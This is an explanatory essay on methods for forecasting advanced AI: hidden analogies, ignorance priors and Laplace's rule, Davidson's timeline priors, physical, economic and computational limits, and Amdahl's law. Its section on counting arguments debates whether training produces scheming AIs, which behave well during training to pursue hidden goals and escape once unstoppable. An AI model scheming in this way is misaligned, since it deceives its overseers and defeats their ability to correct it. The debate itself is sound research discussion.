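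Yudkowsky's example of a better explanation is a computer chip. A chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors, if they work as specified, will carry it out, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. The designer could explain this to someone who had never heard of an abacus. Yudkowsky would ask how any system works inside, and he trusts resemblance only between things with the same causes, such as one person's Christmas shopping in different years.

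A mechanism shared by apes and AI removes the reliance on analogy only if evidence from elsewhere shows that it operates in AI and is strong enough to produce the result. Suppose someone proposes that the more intelligent party wins because it predicts its opponent's moves better than the opponent predicts its moves. In chess we can confirm something like this without apes, because computers reached world-champion level in 1997 and we can examine their games. Outside chess, human behavior may be as hard to predict as the weather, and the side that predicts worse may control the power supply. If the only evidence that better prediction outweighs such advantages is that humans prevailed over chimpanzees, the argument still depends on the analogy.

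An argument can fail this check and still have a true conclusion, as Yudkowsky's main example shows. He wrote that expecting a neural network to think made as little sense as building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, and a later commenter on his post noted that the example has aged badly. Yudkowsky also claimed that nobody could design an AI without being able to explain, with no reference to brains, how its algorithm would produce intelligence. Developers have made a lot of progress without such an explanation by building networks and measuring what they could do, so the comparison with the brain turned out to be a good source of hypotheses.

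In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson (2008) objects to the distinction between deep and superficial features, arguing that a feature's importance depends on the question. A hammer's color doesn't affect how hard it is to carry, but it matters if we want to hang the hammer on a wall as decoration. Hanson argued on these grounds that research on innovation and economic growth could tell us something about the creation of machine minds. He may be right, but he would still have to show that the causes of past growth will operate in the same way when machines do the thinking.

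### Barnett's picture of AIs born into society

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Barnett also predicts that AIs will share many of our concepts and provide friendship to hundreds of millions of people. The critic who heard a comparison with children in this picture wrote that the prediction that AIs would be everywhere and befriending us would sound alarming if the description had begun with incomprehensible alien minds that had learned from an internet full of material on manipulating people. He added that providing friendship is different from being a friend.

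Another commenter, who likes comparing AI to aliens, said his own view included the same claims, except the one that engineers will directly determine how AIs behave. He called that false until researchers understand the inside of these systems much better. So the predictions about where AIs will be and what they will learn from do not depend on the comparison with children, but the comfort a reader takes from them might. The claim about engineers could justify that comfort, but it is the one the two sides dispute.

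Barnett did not offer the picture as an argument, so it supports no conclusion and the check does not apply to it. A reader who feels reassured by it still needs a separate reason for that reassurance.

### How the check goes wrong

Applied too broadly, the check flags every general concept. Some of Barnett's commenters cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that nobody can think without analogies. Another called the whole field of AI a pile of analogies, since "attention" and "reward" are technical terms borrowed from psychology. If borrowing a word were enough to fail, no argument about AI would pass. A better test is to imagine that the original case turned out differently. If psychologists discovered that human attention works in some unexpected way, the part of a language model called attention would still perform the same calculation. But if biologists discovered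 that humans prevailed over other apes because they were resistant to some disease, the claim that intelligence brings control would lose much of its support.

The opposite mistake is to accept a premise because its wording is abstract. A reader might, for example, accept the chimpanzee comparison once it is restated as a law about intelligent beings. Asking which cases anyone has examined usually shows that the evidence still comes from apes. Readers can accept reassuring claims for the same reason. Barnett called his picture a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", and David Manheim replied in the comments that this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Manheim objected that the word "straightforward" made steady change sound like the natural assumption, though Barnett had given no explicit model to show that change would be steady.

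The choice of a rival case can also be unfair. When Barnett proposed the golden retriever as an alternative to Cotra's chimpanzee, a commenter objected that the dog was the more selective choice because humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett replied that developers select AI systems for good behavior, much as breeders select dogs, while hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees that way. The check can show that the conclusion depends on these reasons for thinking one animal is closer to AI, but it can't settle which reasons are better.

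## Starting from ignorance: priors that use no precedent

One way to keep historical comparisons out of an argument is to assume as little about the world as possible, since a comparison can enter only through a premise about the world. An ignorance prior is an attempt to do this with probabilities. The oldest method for choosing one is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no reason to think one more likely than another. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces would give each face a probability of one in six.

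Applying the recipe requires a list of possibilities, and the same facts allow many lists. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with an imaginary factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters. The probability that the next cube has sides of 1 centimeter or less depends on whether we treat all lengths, all areas or all volumes as equally likely, even though we know the same things about the factory in each case. If every length from 0 to 2 is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. The faces have areas of up to 4 square centimeters, and the small cubes are those with an area of 1 or less, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Volumes run up to 8 cubic centimeters, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

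Dates for advanced AI have the same problem. Either it arrives by 2036 or it doesn't, which suggests a probability of 1/2. If we list "by 2036", "between 2037 and 2100", "later" and "never", the probability drops to 1/4.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, explain why the principle of indifference seems so natural anyway. It gives the right answer for dice, but only because manufacturers make dice that land on each face equally often. If a tumbling die were equally likely to stop in any orientation, it would often come to rest on a corner.

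The 16 possible sequences of safety-test results raise the same difficulty, because two ways of assigning probabilities can both look like ignorance while only one allows learning from experience. An analyst who treats all 16 sequences as equally likely learns nothing about the fourth result from the first three. She could instead treat each possible *number* of passes, from zero to four, as equally likely. The sequence with four passes then has a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/16, and after three passes she should expect a fourth with a probability of 80 percent.

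### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turned this way of learning into a rule. He assumed that every trial in a series has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

We can derive the rule without calculus. Picture a line one meter long and drop a marker on it at random. The marker's distance from the left end, in meters, is the unknown chance of success. Each trial drops a ball on the line at random, and the trial succeeds if the ball lands to the left of the marker. So *n* trials all fail only if the marker is the leftmost of *n* + 1 objects. Each object is equally likely to be the leftmost, so this has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, *n* + *m* trials all fail with a probability of 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the first *n* trials have already failed, the chance that the next *m*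 fail too is the ratio of these two numbers, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then was a failed attempt to build advanced AI, there have been 70 failures. The chance of a success in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12 percent.

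Using his rule and his count of past sunrises, Laplace put the chance that the sun won't rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the same rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year but gives a man of 80 an 81/82 chance, because he has survived more years. Anyone who knows about aging can see that this is wrong, but we may not know enough about AI to notice a similar mistake.

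Laplace's assumption also gives no weight to the possibility that the event can never happen, because a chance of exactly zero is a single point among infinitely many. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane assigned that possibility its own probability. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the chance of a first exception then shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of trials. If we begin by splitting our probability equally between "advanced AI is impossible" and Laplace's assumption, 70 years of failure raise the probability that it is impossible from 1/2 to 71/72. The chance of advanced AI within the next ten years is then about 0.2 percent, compared with 12 percent under Laplace's assumption alone. Even if "impossible" starts with only a tenth of the probability, the chance is 1.4 percent.

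### What counts as a trial

At the start of the field, the forecast from Laplace's rule depended heavily on the assumed length of a trial. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates that in 1956 the rule would have given a 91 percent chance of success within ten years if a trial is one year, 83 percent if it is two years and 99 percent if it is a month. The length of a trial hardly matters now. Counting in months gives 840 failures and 120 further trials, so the chance for the next ten years is 120/961, or 12.5 percent.

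It matters much more if we count something other than time. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown tenfold roughly 20 times since the late 1950s. Suppose each of those increases was one failed trial and there will be 7 more increases in the next ten years. The chance of success in that time is then 7/28, or 25 percent. The 7 is itself a forecast, since it requires training runs to grow fivefold every year for a decade. If there are only 4 more increases, the chance is 16 percent.

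The difference arises because, when the numbers are fairly large, the formula gives roughly the share of all trials, past and future, that fall in the period we are asking about. Ten years are an eighth of the time from 1956 to 2036, while 7 tenfold increases are about a quarter of 27.

Ignorance can't tell us which share to use. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an introduction to Davidson's method, notes that compute trials treat growth in training computation as a key driver of AI progress. That is a claim about how AI works, and the evidence for it comes from AI's own record. Counting calendar years also assumes something about AI, that a year of work by the small field of the 1960s had the same chance of success as a year of work now. In Norton's terms, the rule needs a material fact to support it. One reader of the LessWrong copy of the introduction,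 *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, doubted that it makes sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial.

The starting date causes similar trouble. Davidson considers starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Laplace's rule then gives a 27 percent chance for the next ten years. He also considers starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. That gives about 0.1 percent, although he thinks ancient years should count for less because technology advanced so slowly then.

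### Where Davidson's first-trial probability comes from

Before any trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 1/2. Davidson considers this far too high for an ambitious research project, and he shows that starting so high also raises today's estimate. He therefore replaces the 1/2 with a lower number, the first-trial probability. If this is 1/*N*, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

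The formula also depends on how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate, which Davidson expresses as a number of imaginary "virtual successes". Suppose the estimate is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/150. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, and with 10 it hardly moves, to 1/105. Davidson finds the update with one virtual success the most reasonable, and the formula above assumes it.

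He uses history to estimate the first-trial probability. He is forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. His estimate draws on four reference classes and counts each year as one trial.

| Reference class | What Davidson infers about the first-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
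|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or else the method predicts too many breakthroughs | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130, assuming there have been two | Somewhat informative |
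| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class he lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, and his conservative estimate is meant to allow for that. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

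So past research fields, past inventions and old mathematical problems did supply the first-trial probability of 1/300, and that number determines most of the forecast. Seventy years of failure only reduce the yearly chance to 1/370, which gives a 2.6 percent chance for the next ten years. Davidson, using data up to 2020, got 4 percent for the period to 2036. First-trial probabilities from 1/3000 to 1/50 would have given him 0.5 to 12 percent. When he also counted researchers' work and computing power, and allowed for other starting dates and for the possibility that AGI is impossible, his central estimate was 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

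*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends the method as a check on forecasts built from the details of AI development, since those forecasts may share the same errors. The method can serve as a check because it relies on precedents instead, so someone who rejects precedents can't use it. If we cross out the four classes, as in the check for hidden analogies, we have no reason to favor 1/300 over 1/2 or 1/10,000. Davidson also deliberately leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI because he wanted to construct a starting point, so his 8 percent is not a complete forecast.

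### Counting the goals an AI might have

Writers on AI risk have applied the principle of indifference to what advanced AI will want as well as to when it will arrive. The usual argument is that an AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, that only a few of these are compatible with human survival, and that without a reason to expect one of those few, we should expect a goal that is incompatible with it.

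Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* develops a version of this argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training to pursue hidden goals later. A model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward without scheming, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. In that sense, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith prefers a version he calls "hazy". In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we learn something about training that counts against it.

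Belrose and Pope answer with a parody argument about overfitting, which is when a neural network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network must implement a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while an overfitting network can give any outputs on them. There are therefore more overfitting networks, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

They illustrate this with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A network that has seen 992 of the pairs could fit all of them and still give any answer to each of the rest, so almost every function that fits the examples is useless at addition. Yet when researchers trained networks on this task, the networks could add pairs they had never seen. Ordinary training avoids networks that overfit, even though such networks exist.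 One team deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and no better than chance on other data, and these often lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

The parody shows that we can't infer what training will produce from the number of functions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that it is unlikely, so this figure has to rest on their other claims about training. One is that networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behavior abruptly when it sees a chance to escape.

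Carlsmith replied with an example about Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Learning that he went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, doesn't tell us much about where he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, the fact that training avoids overfitting shows that one use of counting gave a wrong answer, but not that training avoids schemers. To show that, critics would have to identify the property that training favors and explain why schemers lack it.

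He also thinks the critics need a replacement for indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, we wouldn't put a 50 percent chance on any particular resident. This is fair, but the murderer and restaurant examples both come with a list of possibilities. Nobody has a list of the goals an AI might acquire, and the cube factory shows how much the probabilities depend on the list.

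Alex Turner, an AI researcher, explained the error differently in a memo responding to a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He now calls his own earlier papers, which proved results about power-seeking by averaging over random goals, irrelevant counting arguments. He thinks a sound argument would have to count settings of a network's parameters, not functions. Far more settings may implement one function than another, so counting functions can be badly misleading. Nobody knows what share of the settings leads to scheming, and Turner thinks anyone who could work it out could probably advance the theory of deep learning. He limits his conclusion to language models trained on text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback. He does not extend it to systems trained to act autonomously, which have since become much more important.

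The dispute continued into 2026, when Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compared the counting argument with the creationist claim that evolution could never have found a working protein among so many useless ones. Evolution did not have to search all of them, because it modified proteins that already worked. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the eye are about 96 percent alike. Gyges is arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a mature AI's preferences are extremely unlikely to match ours, however people train it.

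This argument uses a precedent, but it passes the check because its reason still holds without the creationists and the proteins. Developers don't draw minds at random. They adjust existing systems step by step, using data that mostly comes from humans. This undercuts any claim of near-certainty that depends on counting, but it doesn't show that the systems within reach are safe. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still bring about a disaster, and that training on material with no human content, such as pure mathematics, would teach an AI few human values.

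### Solomonoff's prior

Several defenders of the counting argument now say they never meant to treat all goals as equally likely. They would give more weight to simpler goals. The mathematical model for this is a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

Solomonoff assigned probabilities to data by considering a computer that reads programs written as strings of 0s and 1s, with each digit chosen by a coin toss. A particular 5-digit program has a probability of 1/32, and a particular 15-digit program has a probability of 1/32,768. A sequence is more probable when more programs produce it and when those programs are shorter.

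This is still a kind of counting. Among all strings of 20 binary digits, 32,768 begin with a given 5-digit program and only 32 begin with a given 15-digit program, because the shorter program leaves more digits free. Counting strings therefore gives a different answer from counting functions, and it avoids the parody's conclusion. A program that adds is short and a program that stores millions of arbitrary wrong answers is long, so far more strings begin with the program that adds.

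A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay used this to defend the argument about goals. An instruction to pursue whatever goal some leftover random digits encode, he argued, is shorter than an instruction to be helpful, because helpfulness takes space to describe. He was replying to a reader who thought counting arguments too pessimistic and had cited an experiment on a video-game agent. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right and ignore the coin. When the trainers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training runs, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those runs. The commenter answered that the agent was far too simple to scheme, while a capable schemer would behave correctly in every run whatever its goal. That may be right, but then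 the argument depends on assuming that the AI is a capable schemer.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Suppose one language has a short command for "obey", and another has one for "obey until you can escape". Obedience is then the simpler explanation of an AI's good record in the first language, but obedience until it can escape is simpler in the second. This is the same problem as Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue", with program length in place of familiar words.

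Solomonoff's supporters reply with the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other by adding a translation program, so switching languages changes the length of every shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to the length of the data as the data grow. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this amount can be as large as we like. For any particular sequence, two suitably chosen languages can assign probabilities that differ by any ratio. The choice of language therefore matters most when there are few data, and nobody has yet observed any of the most advanced systems in these arguments.

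No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, so we would have to approximate it, and Sterkenburg shows that this brings the problem back in a worse form. For any prediction method a computer can run, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly, by always choosing a next digit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. Every usable method therefore does well on some sequences and badly on others. For any such method we can also find a language in which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff rules out none of them.

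Sterkenburg concludes that we should ask which assumptions a learning method makes and when they are appropriate. Researchers can study this by experiment in neural networks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) set the parameters of networks at random and found that the networks implemented simple functions far more often than complicated ones, using a common data compression method to measure simplicity. Sterkenburg regards this as a possibly significant finding about one particular bias, not as a sign that networks follow a universal rule. The experiment used small logical functions, whose simplicity is easy to measure. To repair the counting argument in the way Turner asks, someone would have to run a similar study of scheming.

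## Using physical and economic limits

Physical and economic limits let a forecaster rule out some outcomes without estimating how likely the others are. Every AI system runs on a machine that uses energy, takes up space and sends signals between its parts, and the laws of physics limit all three, even for machines nobody has built yet. But these physical limits are often too high to matter in practice. Electricity grids, chip factories and construction schedules restrict AI much sooner, although our knowledge of them depends on facts that may change.

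### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Lloyd explains the reasoning in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Afterward the cell is in the same state whatever it held before. But the laws of motion never turn two different states into one, so the difference must survive somewhere. If nothing else in the computer records it, it survives in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which can now be in twice as many states. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by *k* ln 2. At temperature *T*, the computer must therefore give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

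The computing equipment at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Tennessee, can draw about 946 megawatts, or 946 million joules a second, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Under Landauer's limit, it could erase at most 3.3 × 10²⁹ bits a second at 300 kelvin.

To compare this with the building's computing power, we need to know how many bits a calculation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) notes that an arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8. That erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. By the same reasoning, an operation on 16-bit numbers erases about 20 bits, so Landauer's limit would allow the building at most 1.6 × 10²⁸ of these operations a second. Epoch AI projected that from July 2026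 the building would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second. The whole building would then perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ a second, about 15 million times less than the limit.

Chips built with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips, will stop becoming more energy-efficient long before they reach that limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates where they will stop by starting from Landauer's minimum and adding the energy a working chip needs. A transistor must use perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum to store a bit reliably. Even a simple operation on 4-bit numbers switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and charging the wires between them probably takes more energy than the switching. Ho and colleagues tried many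 combinations of plausible values and put an even chance on improvement ending before chips become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. That figure is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction.

| Equipment in a 946-megawatt data center | 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 as projected for July 2026 | about 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Best chips of the present type (middle estimate by Ho and colleagues) | about 2.7 × 10²³ |
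| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin | about 1.6 × 10²⁸ |

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to every possible computer. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can carry out any computation in steps that can be run backward, so it never has to erase anything. Engineers have built circuits on this principle that waste much less heat. Lloyd points out that a real machine would still give off some heat because it would have to erase its errors, and the amount would depend on how often it made them.

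### Speed and distance

Lloyd's own limit concerns speed, and it applies even to a machine that wastes no heat. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with energy *E* to change from one distinguishable state to another, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

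Lloyd applied this to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram. If it could use all the energy in its mass, it would perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. He estimates that it could still reach about 10⁴⁰ if its matter stayed as ordinary atoms. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* claims limits a thousand times lower than his for work split among many processors and a billion times lower for work done in sequence. The lower of these is still about 10⁴¹, so the reduction makes no difference to any question about AI this century.

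The speed of light matters more in practice. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimeters during one clock tick of an H100 chip. A signal needs about 6,000 ticks to cross a building one kilometer long, so a data center can't work as one fast processor. Its chips have to do most of their work separately and exchange results now and then. That suits jobs that can be split into many parts, but does little for a job in which each step depends on the one before.

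### Problems that more computing cannot solve

Mathematics also limits what computers can do, however much energy they have. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Any such checker would fail, because a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

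For similar reasons, no method can determine for every possible AI program whether it will ever take some forbidden action. This limit applies to a superhuman AI inspecting its successors as well as to a human inspector. But engineers can prove that a particular program is safe in some respect, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. Turing's result also doesn't show that people can do something machines can't, because nobody has shown that people can answer his question for every program.

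Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a lock has 400 on-off switches and opens for only one of their roughly 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ combinations. Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe, treated as a computer, can have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. No AI will ever open this lock by trying every combination. But if the lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, anyone can open it in at most 400 tries. The limit rules out trying every combination, but a clue such as the click can make another method possible.

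A proposed proof that AI cannot learn to be like humans runs into this difficulty. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines the proof, which its inventors named the Ingenia Theorem. The inventors imagine a learner that receives examples of situations and of how people behave in them, and must find a reasonably short program that picks suitable behavior noticeably more often than chance. They conclude that this problem is intractable because an efficient solution would also solve another problem already known to be intractable. But a problem counts as intractable when no efficient method solves *every* case of it, including cases like the silent lock. Human behavior is full of regularities and may be one of the easier cases, a possibility that a proof about AI would have to rule out.

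Chaos limits prediction because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, an error of a hundredth of a degree would grow to about ten degrees in ten days. Forecasting another ten days equally well would require instruments about a thousand times more accurate. An AI with unlimited computing power would face the same problem, because computation can't make up for the missing measurements.

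Chaos therefore counts against stories in which a superintelligent system foresees every consequence of its plans years in advance. It is a weaker objection to stories in which the system acts, checks the result and adjusts. A person balancing a broomstick on one hand can't predict where it will be leaning in a minute, but can keep it upright by correcting small errors as they occur.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim

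Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They classify the brain as a complex system, meaning, among other things, that it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its behavior depends on context, and it has no stable set of possible states. Computers can only run mathematical models, and in their view nobody can build an adequate model of such a system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in a review, calls this claim about models the linchpin of the book.

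Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated the argument in October in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Their formal version uses ergodic processes, in which following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 90 percent of what she started with, so nearly everybody goes broke while a few lucky players raise the average.

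In one kind of gamble, a player who judged her own prospects by the average outcome would be badly wrong. Landgrebe and Smith think AI developers make a comparable mistake by assuming that the situations a system will meet resemble those in its training data. They argue that this assumption always fails because human life is not ergodic. They admit that the gamble is easy to model but say that real complex systems are not.

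The physicalist reply starts from the fact that the brain is a physical object.

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its behavior follows physical laws.
3. According to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed, a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as we like.

It follows that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that simulating a brain would require knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and of the surroundings that act on them. They also argue that even a perfect copy of one brain would not predict an open-ended world.

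The point about the particles is fair, since engineers can't use a simulation that nobody can set up, but it shows only that one route to AI is impractical. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown AGI to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not logically impossible, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary.

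The second reply seems to refute the proof. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to unpredictable situations without preparation. It does so without containing a complete model of itself or the world, so adequate responses don't require one. Their argument needs the further premise that a machine must reproduce the system that gives humans their abilities. That premise is a hidden analogy, because it treats the brain as the pattern for anything that can do the same work. Chess programs are a competing example, since they beat every human player without modeling how any of them thinks.

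Landgrebe and Smith's objection about training data is more worrying, because a system can do well on familiar problems and fail on new ones. They cite a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed on a popular programming test. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems, and signs that several companies' models had seen some of the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith accept that failing a flawed test doesn't show a lack of ability. They predict that machines will fail on problems unlike anything in their training material, which researchers can check by writing new problems.

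### Power, chips, data and construction time

AI developers will run short of electricity connections long before they reach Landauer's limit. Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026 the data center with the most power, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest data center under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Most of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

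*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but can't deliver it where data centers need it. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an analysis by the insurance broker Howden in which data centers' demand for power grows by 19 percent a year and the grid by 2 percent. TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions* cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that American power projects built from 2018 to 2024 took a median of more than four years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. In Northern Virginia, expanding transmission lines can take eight years or more. Some companies are building their own gas plants to avoid the wait.

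Chips are another constraint. A Stanford course page puts yearly growth at 45 percent for chip production, 35 percent for the networks between chips and 15 percent for power, and assumes that computing capacity grows only as fast as the slowest of these. At power's 15 percent, capacity would take about five years to double. Yet Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Both can be true for a while, because developers can put a larger share of total capacity at one site and newer chips do more computation per joule.

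Money eventually becomes a limit too. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year and that most computing power probably does not go to the companies building the most advanced models. Those companies can keep growing for some time by taking a larger share of that computing power. After that, the whole buildout would have to speed up, which Epoch AI thinks would require dramatic economic changes.

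Construction times help most with forecasts for the next year or two. The first Colossus data center took 122 days to build, but Epoch AI estimates that one to two years is more typical and that sites of more than a gigawatt take one to three years. Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has started, and the largest site it expects by January 2028 has a little over three times the computing power of Colossus 2. This is a good guide but not a firm limit, because somebody could still build a larger site quickly or train a model across several sites.

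Data is harder to treat as a limit. People have written a finite amount of text, but no physical law determines how much of it a learner needs. Developers also create new data by having their models practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. A shortage of text might therefore slow progress in fields where answers are hard to check but barely affect mathematics and programming.

All these estimates describe AI companies and their suppliers, so we can still use most of them under moderate rejection. The median wait for a grid connection is an exception, because it comes from a reference class of earlier power projects. Without it, we can still look up the agreements for a particular site. Which obstacles persist depends on human decisions, and governments or companies willing to pay more could remove some of them.

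### Amdahl's law

A limit can also come from a small part of a job that nobody can speed up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 95 spent on analysis and programming that AI could do and 5 on waiting for a chemical reaction. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 days, about a seventh of the original time. If AI does its part a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over 5 days. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't be done more than 20 times as fast.

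The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel processors in 1967. If a share *f* of the work can't be sped up and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

which can't exceed 1/*f*. The formula is pure arithmetic and so passes even strict rejection, but the value of *f* is a fact about the project, and it need not stay the same. AI might design an experiment that needs only one day of waiting, which would raise the ceiling to 100. Even a ceiling of 20 allows twenty years of research in one, so an argument that bottlenecks make AI harmless has to say how low the ceiling is.

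*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as including some tasks that only humans can do, whose share shrinks as AI improves. The model's results depend partly on how quickly that share shrinks. The model leaves out any shortage of the computing power needed for training and experiments.

### The elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the slow part. Economists use a more general measure, the elasticity of substitution (*σ*), which describes how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the price of labor rises by 1 percent relative to the price of machines, *σ* is the percentage by which firms increase their use of machines relative to labor.

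Growth models often combine computing power *K* and research labor *L*, including labor done by AI, in the formula

*Y* = [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *Y* is research output and *a* is the weight on computing power. The table shows what happens when both inputs start at 1 with equal weights and AI then multiplies research labor by a million while computing power stays the same.

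| *σ* | Research output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The inputs work only in fixed proportions |
| 0.5 | 2 | Extra labor soon stops helping |
| 1 | 1,000 | Extra labor always helps, but less and less |
| 2 | about 250,000 | Labor largely replaces computing power |

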